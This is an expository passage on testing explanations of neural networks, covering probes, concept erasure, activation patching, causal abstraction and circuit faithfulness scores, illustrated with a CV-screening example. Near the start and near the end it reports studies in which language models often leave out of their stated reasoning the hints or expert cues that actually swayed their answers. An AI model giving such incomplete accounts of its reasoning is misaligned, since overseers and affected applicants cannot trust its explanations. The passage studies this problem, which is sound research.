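Newer models don't always do better. On questions about social bias, Matton and colleagues found GPT-3.5 more faithful than the more capable GPT-4o. But Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) compared dozens of models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* and found that larger and more capable ones were consistently more faithful. They used a simpler test, inserting a word into the input and checking whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. Both findings may be right, because a model could be better at reporting the influence of a stray word than the influence of somebody's gender.

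Tests of this kind have to account for long explanations. If a test counted only omissions, a model that repeated its whole input would get a perfect score, because it would mention every word that mattered. Measuring the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it avoids this problem. Suppose 10 of 100 inserted words change the answer. A wordy model mentions 9 of those 10 and 45 of the 90 that make no difference, for a correlation of 0.24. A terse model mentions 5 of the 10 and none of the 90, for a correlation of 0.69. Whether the terse model is more faithful depends on what the reader needs. Somebody checking for discrimination might prefer the wordy model because it leaves out only one influence, while the terse model leaves out five.

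Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an experiment by researchers at Anthropic shows why that reasoning isn't evidence of its own faithfulness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

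### Regression against randomised trials

Researchers in other fields have checked regressions against experiments on a much larger scale. Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer used 663 advertising experiments at Facebook in *Close Enough?* (2023). Each experiment had randomly kept an advertisement from some users, so the researchers knew its true effect. They ignored the randomisation and tried to recover the effect by comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't, using more than 5,000 recorded features of each user.

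One of their methods, double machine learning, gave the right answer in the simulated subscription data, where every confounder it needed was available, but it did badly on the Facebook advertising data. For outcomes such as purchases, advertising raised the outcome by 5% in the median experiment, while the median estimate from double machine learning was 24%. Facebook shows advertisements to people it expects to respond, and even 5,000 features did not capture everything behind that choice.

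A regression on four labels controls for far less than that, so a confounder without a label, such as how polished a CV is, could mislead someone explaining a text model in the same way.

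## How do researchers test whether an internal component causes a decision?

Changing a model's inputs can show which parts of a CV affect its decision, but not how the model computes that decision. For example, two models that add three numbers could start with different pairs and still give the same total for every input. To tell them apart, an investigator has to examine or change the values inside them.

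### Reading a concept from the activations

A common way to look inside is to use a probe, which is often a logistic regression on the activations at one layer. With activations *h*₁ to *hₙ*, a probe for management experience has the form

log-odds(the CV shows experience) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *wₙhₙ*

The researcher runs the model on labelled CVs, records the activations, trains the probe on some of the CVs and tests it on the rest. If the probe is right much more often than it would be by always guessing the most common label, the layer carries information about experience.

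But this is a regression on observational data, so it can be confounded. Joshi and colleagues point out that when a layer's activations predict a refusal, some other concept in an earlier layer may affect both the activations and the refusal. A probe can also detect a concept that has no effect on the decision, such as a degree that a screening network encodes in its first layer but doesn't use afterward.

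Real networks have this problem too. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that networks encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require, and that probes can beat chance even when the labels are noise.

### Removing the concept

Elazar and colleagues proposed removing a property from a model's activations to see whether it gets worse at its task. They studied BERT, which predicts words from their context, and removed properties such as a word's part of speech. To do this they used INLP, one of the methods later tested on the restaurant reviews.

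INLP begins by training a linear probe. Let *w* be the direction in the activations that the probe relies on, scaled to length 1. The method subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

*h′* = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Other directions may still carry traces of the property, so INLP trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the subtraction until the latest probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues then passed the cleaned activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

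| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common label | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

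Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. A probe could detect the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy, so BERT apparently doesn't use it in the final layer. It might still use it in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues note. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property affected BERT's predictions.

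These figures come from words that BERT could see in the text. BERT learned mostly by guessing hidden words, and the result for phrases is less clear in that setting. Removing information about where a phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random removal lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore use this information slightly when guessing a hidden word.

The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. BERT's activations at each word have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves just 30, and removing that many at random also ruined the model's word accuracy. Elazar and colleagues also checked whether their method, INLP, had removed more than the property itself by giving the correct label back to the model and retraining the last step. This restored word accuracy completely for parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP must have removed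 other useful information along with the grammatical relations.

LEACE, a newer method, reduces this collateral damage by making the smallest change that stops every linear classifier from detecting the concept. A later nonlinear layer might still recover the concept, and correlated concepts can also lose information. LIBERTy used LEACE for its linear erasure tests, and the results were still a poor guide to causal effects. Erasure removes the model's information about experience, but an applicant wants to know what the model would do with different information.

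### Swapping activations

Activation patching answers the applicant's kind of question by giving the network a value from another run. To test whether some component of a screening network carries the effect of management experience, an investigator could

1. run the network on a CV that shows experience and save the component's activation;
2. run it on the same CV with the experience deleted, and record the probability of a shortlisting;
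3. run it on the second CV again, but replace the component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers recompute;
4. compare the probabilities from steps 2 and 3.

Researchers keep the second CV's text and the network's weights fixed, and only the activations that depend on the replaced one can change. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the component is enough to carry the whole effect of experience on this CV. If it stays at 0.2, either the component doesn't carry the effect or something else in the network blocks it.

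We can also patch in the other direction, putting the activation from the CV without experience into the run on the CV with experience. This tests whether the network needs the component. The two tests can give different results if either of two components is enough for a shortlisting. Patching one of them into the run without experience then raises the probability to 0.8, but replacing one in the run with experience leaves the probability unchanged.

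A variant called path patching separates a component's direct influence on the output from influence that passes through other components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They changed what one part of the network sent along a chosen route and left the other routes unchanged.

Ablation means replacing an activation in order to delete the information it carries. The investigator has to choose the replacement, and the choice matters. Imagine a unit whose value is 12 for CVs with experience and 10 for the rest, in a network with

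log-odds(shortlist) = −1.39 + 1.39 × (unit − 10)

This gives the familiar probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Replacement | Value of the unit | Probability of a shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Less than one in a million |
| Average, if half the CVs show experience | 11 | 0.5 |
| Value from another CV | 10 or 12 | 0.2 or 0.8 |

Setting the unit to zero suggests that the network would never shortlist anybody without it, but the network never produces a zero there. Using the unit's average value instead is usually better, because it removes the differences between CVs and keeps what they have in common. In this example, however, the network never produces the average, 11, either. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for this kind of research, prefer values from other inputs because the component would really take those values.

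### Testing a whole hypothesis

Patching can show that a component affects a decision without showing what it computes. Causal abstraction is a stricter test. The researcher writes a hypothesis about the computation as a small causal model, matches each variable to a part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable in the model has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

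*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that one unit holds *a* + *b*:

*P* = *a* + *b*

output = *P* + *c*

Researchers test the hypothesis with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, called the base, but set the unit to the value it has on a second input, called the source. For example, the base could be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). In the causal model, *P* is 3 on the base and 9 on the source, so replacing 3 with 9 changes the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, giving the unit its source value should also make the network output 12.

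| What the unit really holds | Its value on the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| *a* + *c* | 11 | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 16 | 16 |
| Something the output doesn't depend on | – | 6 |

An output of 13 would refute the hypothesis but wouldn't show whether the unit holds *b* + *c* or *a* + *c*. Using (4, 6, 9) as the source would distinguish these cases, because the first three rows then give different outputs of 13, 16 and 15.

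For an exact causal abstraction, the outputs have to match for every base and source:

network(base | do(unit = its value on source)) = model(base | do(*P* = its value on source))

A probe can detect a value even if the network never uses it. If the network computed *a* + *b* but didn't use the sum, a probe would still find it, but the swap would leave the output at 6.

Real networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. Some agreement happens by chance. If the unit holds *b* + *c* and all the numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 10, the wrong hypothesis that it holds *a* + *b* will still predict the correct output in 6.7% of swaps.

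Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this experiment on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Because a quantity in a network like this is usually spread over many activations rather than held in one unit, they used distributed alignment search, which looks for the directions in the activations along which swaps most often produce the result the hypothesis predicts.

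Pîslar and colleagues could swap each of the three numbers separately in the first four layers, so the network had not started adding there. It had finished by layer 11. In the layers between, *a* + *b* fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has no access to *c* while it processes *b*. But no partial sum fitted completely. The researchers concluded that the network is in different states for different inputs, and they got better results with a causal model that switches between hypotheses depending on the numbers.

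The hypothesis that the chosen directions hold the whole sum and the output copies it was perfectly accurate at every layer, including layers where the network had not added anything. It implies only that swapping everything relevant will swap the answer, which would be true of almost any method of adding. A high score is therefore little evidence for a hypothesis unless its prediction could easily have failed.

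Researchers can also use these swaps during training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method for training a network to match a chosen causal model under interchange interventions.

### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that is thought to perform a particular task. In a well-known example, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary".

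Their circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John", so the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it and measured the logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right name's probability to the wrong name's. The full model averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". The circuit alone averaged 0.46 less, or 87% of the full model's value.

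Researchers often use a version of this score that also subtracts what remains when the whole network is ablated:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

Here *m* is the logit difference. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's preference, and a score of 1 means the circuit's preference is exactly as strong as the model's. The score measures behavioural faithfulness because it compares outputs, although those outputs come from an intervention on the network.

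The score can go well above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. A circuit can outperform the full model if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found such components in GPT-2 small. These heads act like the name movers but push the output away from the names instead of toward them, perhaps keeping the model from being too confident.

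A good score doesn't prove that a circuit is complete either. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then ran a harder test in which they disabled the same heads in the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit passed when they chose heads at random or disabled one type at a time. But when they searched for the combinations that produced the largest gap between the two, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference they had set out to explain.

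They also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, but random knockouts were enough to show that it was incomplete. A researcher who compared the two circuits only on faithfulness would have picked the worse account of the network.

The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model works by finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested passages that mention Mary again, in an extra sentence about her good day, before John hands over a bottle of milk. GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples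 without the circuit.

### How much depends on the ablation?

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in other ways that seemed equally reasonable. Some gave results above 100% and others below 0%. A result below 0% would mean the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

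Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They also varied whether they ablated whole heads or only the connections between them, whether they replaced the ablated values with an average or with values from another sentence, and whether they ablated a head at every word or only where the circuit didn't need it. Ablating connections raised the circuit's score considerably, while using values from other sentences or ablating at every word lowered it.

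A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real sentences, Miller and colleagues found a few percentages in the tens of thousands. The circuit they tested matched the model on average but was a poor match for many individual sentences. The spread of the scores therefore matters as well as the mean when explaining a single decision.

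The scores vary partly because different ablations remove different information. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This deletes the information about which name is correct but keeps the information that a name should come next. Setting the activations to zero deletes both, so a circuit has to do more to pass the test.

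Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny networks with known workings. One network calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters. The network needs that connection if the test replaces its values with zeros, but not if the test replaces them with values from another text, because the positions are the same in every text. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these networks, but all three were perfect when Miller and colleagues compared their results with the correct answer for the kind of ablation the methods used.

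### Current practice

MIB addresses this problem by fixing the input pairs and scoring rules in advance. It covers four small open models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B, and its tasks include Wang and colleagues' sentences, arithmetic and school science questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition based on MIB.

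One of MIB's main scores for circuits is the distance between circuit and model. MIB measures the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and averages how far the results are from 1, so lower scores are better. Randomly chosen circuits score about 0.75. A method would get the same score if its circuits' faithfulness stayed at 0 until they included half of the connections, then rose steadily to 1.

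| Task for Llama 3.1 8B | Random circuits | Information flow routes | Best causal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (Mary and John) | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Simple questions about colours | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Easier science questions | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

The causal methods estimate the effect of patching each connection. Information flow routes, a non-causal method, includes a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. The causal methods did far better on every task, and the non-causal method twice did worse than chance.

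This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks for the critics who say that explanations must be causal. MIB scores a circuit by patching, which favours methods that look for the effects of patching. Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a network that they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check the answers directly. On that network, information flow routes ranked a real connection above a false one 71% of the time. The best causal method did so 81% of the time, and another leading one also scored 71%. Patching every connection individually, which should be the most exact method, scored only 28%, worse than random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing connections one at a time can miss what happens when several change together. This is only one network, but it shows that the large gaps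 in the table are partly due to MIB's scoring method.

The competition left little room for improvement on the easier tasks. On colour questions for Qwen 2.5, for example, the best distance fell from 0.05 to 0.04. No method was best in every case, and one that did very well on most tasks scored 0.45 on the colour questions for Llama.

MIB's other track uses interchange interventions to test whether researchers can locate a particular variable. One hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If so, replacing the carried 1 in 17 + 25 (the base) with the carried 0 from 30 + 47 (the source) should change the answer from 42 to 32. These are the interchange intervention accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B at whichever layer worked best.

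| Variable | Swapping all the activations at one position | Distributed alignment search | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a list of choices | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| Country that a city is in | 53% | 64% | 79% |
| The carried one | 45% | 65% | 65% |

The hypothesis about multiple-choice questions holds up well. The one about carrying is wrong for about a third of the swaps. Either Llama doesn't add the way schoolchildren do, or it does and the search failed to find the right activations, but the accuracy can't show which. Mueller and colleagues also found that features from sparse autoencoders, which had disappointed Google DeepMind's team, were no better than ordinary activations for locating variables.

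The new methods in the last column extend distributed alignment search so that it can combine activations nonlinearly. Arad and colleagues warn that the more flexible of these methods might learn to compute the variable themselves. A swap could then give the expected output even if the model had never used that variable, much as a probe can detect a concept that plays no part in the decision.

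## If an explanation passes these tests, is it the right one?

A swap that gives the wrong total refutes the claim that a component holds *a* + *b*. A correct total is harder to interpret, because a rival explanation might have predicted it too.

### When another component takes over

A successful patch shows that changing a component is enough to change the output. Researchers often then call that component "the mechanism", but Joshi and colleagues point out that this adds two claims. One is that the component is necessary, meaning that removing it would have changed the output on this input. The other is that it is unique, meaning that nothing else in the network could do the same job.

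The obvious way to test whether a component is necessary is to remove it, but another part of the network may then compensate, as GPT-2's backup heads did when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers. Thomas McGrath and colleagues call this kind of self-repair the hydra effect in their 2023 paper "The Hydra Effect".

Suppose component A in a screening network adds 2.77 to the log-odds when a CV shows management experience. Component B also detects experience, but it adds 2.77 only if A has failed to. For a CV with experience, the results are:

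| Experiment | A adds | B adds | Probability of a shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone | 2.77 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Remove A | 0 | 2.77 | 0.8 |
| Remove B | 2.77 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Remove A and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Removing A makes no difference, so A isn't necessary in the ordinary sense. Yet the whole effect in the original run came from A, as the last row shows by holding B at the value it had in that run. An engineer who wants the network to stop using experience needs the second row, because disabling A won't be enough. Someone explaining the decision the network actually made needs the last row.

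Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both whether a component is enough and whether the network needs it. Here that would show that A is enough but not needed, but it wouldn't reveal B, which has no effect when tested alone. To find B, a researcher has to disable components together, and GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads already make 10,296 pairs.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

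Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to output 1 when exactly one input is 1, the same rule a firm would use if it wanted people with experience or a degree but not both.

They first ran every circuit on its own, without the rest of the network, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then listed the consistent ways of labelling each circuit's neurons with logical operations such as "and" and "or". There were 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in total. Finally, for each of two candidate algorithms, they looked for neurons where every swap gave the result the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

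The larger number is less alarming because two labellings can count as different when they differ at only one neuron. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings for a circuit in a similar network. Two of them differ only at the output neuron, which receives values from two other neurons, P and Q. In one labelling the output neuron computes "not P", and in the other it computes "Q and not P".

| Inputs | P | Q | "Not P" | "Q and not P" |
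|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None (never occurs) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both labels fit because no input makes P and Q 0 at the same time. An intervention that sets both to 0 would show which label is right. An intervention would also resolve the ambiguity in a log where every applicant has both qualifications or neither.

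The 159 matches are harder to explain away, since each has already passed every swap. Some of their differences are only verbal. In the network whose results are printed, two of the algorithms that fit use the same neurons, but one describes a neuron as detecting "both inputs are 1" and the other as detecting "not both". Another algorithm computes the right answer and then checks it against a condition that the answer already meets. But some matches really do disagree about location, since the same algorithm fits whether "at least one input is 1" is assigned to one neuron or to a different one.

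When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm search, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to do several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

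A circuit can pass these tests easily in a network with only four basic inputs, because it has few cases to get right. Language models process far more varied inputs, which should rule out many circuits, but they also have far more components from which to form circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to language models. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, so the problem isn't limited to logic puzzles.

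Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one is right either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node, and they note that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things and make the same predictions. Whether it matters which explanation we choose depends on the question. The 85 circuits all predict the same network output for every input, so an applicant who asks about her CV would get the same answer from any of them, but an engineer who asks which neuron to remove would get different answers from different circuits.

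### A mapping that fits any hypothesis

To run a swap, a researcher needs a mapping that says which activations hold the variable in the hypothesis. Distributed alignment search looks for directions in the activations, so its mappings are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that meets five conditions:

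- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because the mapping can do the arithmetic that the false hypothesis attributes to the network. Suppose a network computes *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, and the false hypothesis is that it starts with *b* + *c*. Every input produces distinct activations, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the input (1, 2, 3), compute *b* + *c* = 5, and put 5 in one slot. The other slots record which input it was. The researcher then replaces the 5 with 12, the value from the input (4, 5, 7). No real input produces this combination of slots, so the mapping can be defined to turn it into any activations,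 including ones that make the network output 1 + 12 = 13, as the false hypothesis predicts.

Sutter and colleagues say their proof relies on an extreme form of overfitting, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a mapping from limited data. So they trained some mappings and tested them on held-out examples. In one task, the network receives two pairs of items, and the correct output is "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. Their most flexible mapping got more than 80% of swaps right on an untrained network with random weights.

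They also used sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their hypothesis was that the model keeps track of whether the names come in the same order the second time. Flexible mappings scored 100% on untrained language models of every size they tested. An untrained model can't be using an algorithm to solve a task that it can't do, so the score must come from the mapping. (These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.)

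The hypothesis that the first network simply copies its first item did not fit in practice, staying at about 50% with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a mapping that was too small, because the network does seem to contain the information.

The natural response is to allow only linear mappings. On the sentences about names, they scored almost perfectly only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose as the model's did. But this restriction assumes that networks store information along directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always. If a linear search fails, the hypothesis could be wrong, or the network could store the variable in some other form. Researchers had the same argument about how flexible a probe should be and never settled it.

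Testing on new inputs helps less than one might expect, because the mappings for untrained models passed on examples that weren't used to find them. A harder test would use new kinds of examples, such as different sentence patterns. It would also make sense to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network and count only the difference between the two networks' results as evidence for the hypothesis.

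### A pathway that the network doesn't normally use

Even a linear mapping can be misleading. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned of an "interpretability illusion", in which an intervention may activate a dormant pathway. Méloux and colleagues summarise the debate that followed.

Our screening network can show how this might happen. Suppose that

log-odds(shortlist) = −1.39 + 2.77*r* + 5.55*d*

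The unit *r* is 1 if the CV shows experience and 0 if it doesn't. The unit *d* is 0 for every real CV, so it never affects a real decision. A third unit, *u*, also records experience, but nothing later in the network uses it. A researcher who doesn't know about *r* takes a CV without experience and replaces its values of *u* and *d* with those from a CV with experience.

| What the researcher swaps | *u* | *d* | Probability of a shortlisting |
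|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| *u* | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| *d* | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both units | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only the sum *u* + *d* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The last row swaps a direction instead of a unit. It sets the sum *u* + *d* to 1, its value in the CV with experience, and leaves the difference *u* − *d* at 0, so both units become 0.5. This switches on *d* and raises the probability to 0.8. The reverse swap, on a CV with experience, sets *d* to −0.5 and lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2. The direction therefore seems to be both sufficient and necessary, although neither unit affected the original decisions. A search for the direction that best represents experience could easily choose this one.

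In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that an explanation found by distributed alignment search still lets researchers predict and control what the model does. Méloux and colleagues think that stating an explanation's purpose clearly resolves the debate. It does for someone who only wants to control the network, since changing the sum works. But an applicant who asks why the network shortlisted her would hear about a pathway that contributed nothing. In this example, a researcher could detect the mistake by noticing that *d* takes a value it never takes on a real CV, or that swapping both units in full does nothing.

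### Claiming less, or requiring more of each part

A researcher whose hypothesis is only partly accurate can limit it to some of the inputs. Pîslar and colleagues used a model that switches between hypotheses to explain how GPT-2 adds three numbers, and they also let some inputs have no hypothesis. They report how many inputs the explanation covers and how accurate it is on swaps, and they found a trade-off between the two. Suppose "*a* + *b* first" predicts 70% of swaps correctly across all inputs, but 95% on the half where it fits best. Reporting the coverage makes clear that the 95% applies to only half of the inputs. The researcher has to check the 95% on fresh data, because picking the best half after seeing the results will produce some improvement by luck. If the inputs are CVs, an applicant whose CV isn't covered still has no explanation.

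Gauderis and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that each part of an explanation must reproduce the corresponding part of the network. Describing a part as "a mathematical function" fails this test because, although the description is always true, nobody could rebuild the part from it. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. This approach would exclude a mapping that does the network's arithmetic for it, if the rebuilt parts had to match the network's own parts rather than the mapping's.

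Choosing the shortest explanation wouldn't always leave only one, since two can be equally short, and Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends partly on the reader. Small errors can also grow when parts work together. If one part is off by 0.1 and the next multiplies its result by 10, the answer is off by 1. Researchers therefore need to check the whole explanation as well as its parts.

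### Deciding in advance what would refute a claim

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for claims about one named variable. The test case is a cue added to multiple-choice questions that attributes a particular wrong answer to an expert. In three models, the cue made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. The models hardly ever mentioned the cue when asked afterwards to explain their answers. Three of the four models tested blamed it in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%. Eftekharizadeh asks whether the computation that writes the explanation uses the identity of the cue, even though the text omits it.

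An intervention on the cue's representation may change the explanation just because any disturbance would. Eftekharizadeh therefore subtracts the effect of a matched intervention that carries no information about which answer the cue named:

specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched one

The conclusion depended on the choice of matched intervention. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations predicted the cue very well (*R*² = 0.95), and changing it had a larger effect than changing a random direction with similar geometry. This held in all three repetitions. The result would have counted as a success if the random direction had been the only comparison, but Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the cue labels. Changing that direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

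The standard also limits what the researcher can do after seeing the results. Eftekharizadeh chose where to intervene before looking at any effects, and analysed each final test set once. If the real intervention does not beat the matched one, the verdict is "not established", because the model may use the cue through an untested route. None of the apparent successes in the three main models passed its control.

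A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and matched interventions had changed the activations by different amounts, and switching cues also changed whether the cue agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh reported both problems along with the pass and did not tighten the rule afterwards. A result can therefore meet every condition set in advance and still have another explanation. The control may also be too strict, because a direction fitted to scrambled labels could still point partly towards the real one. But passing it rules out a specific rival explanation, which a high accuracy score alone doesn't do.

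### Can anyone verify a counterfactual about a network?

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims about language models are "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. This seems a strange claim about software. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that networks are deterministic, that experiments on them are perfectly reproducible, and that researchers can intervene at any point as precisely as they like. Researchers can also record all the background conditions.

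Patching can show what a model would have answered if its activations had been different. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". A researcher can replace its layer 5 activations with the ones it produces for "The Colosseum is in" and run the remaining layers. If the model then answers "Rome", that is what it would have answered with those activations. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching can't settle this by itself, because the researcher also needs a structural model of whatever else determined the original run. But the network is that structural model, and it is available in full.

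The question is easy because it names exact activations, whereas explanations usually name concepts. Suppose we ask what the model would have answered if it hadn't recognised a landmark in Paris. A researcher could replace the activations for the Eiffel Tower with those for the Colosseum, those for the Statue of Liberty, or an average over many landmarks. The model might then answer "Rome", "New York" or something vague. Each rerun is exact, but the answers differ because the question doesn't specify the replacement. A counterfactual about a concept has a single answer only if every set of activations that counts as the same value of the concept leads to the same output. Checking that requires a mapping between activations and concepts, and the experiments on small and untrained networks show that a perfect score can provide little evidence that the mapping is right.

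The answer also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Without component A, our network would still have shortlisted the applicant with probability 0.8 if B could respond, but with probability 0.2 if B were held at 0. Ordinary patching lets later components respond, so it gives 0.8, and a researcher may not notice having made a choice. Joshi and colleagues say that a counterfactual requires specifying which variables stay fixed. Their open questions include when patching a language model gives the same answer as a proper counterfactual.

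They also argue that swap experiments measure agreement across many pairs of inputs and so don't test counterfactuals. That is true of the accuracy score. If a hypothesis predicts 94% of swaps correctly, an applicant can't tell from the score whether a swap involving her CV is among the other 6%. But each swap tests a counterfactual about a single run, and the researcher can perform one on her CV.

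Their warning therefore holds for most claims that name a concept inside the model, but not for claims that specify the activations and what stays fixed, or for many claims that concern only the text. For example, whether this model would have given this CV a different probability without the line about management is a counterfactual question, and we can answer it by deleting the line and running the model once more.
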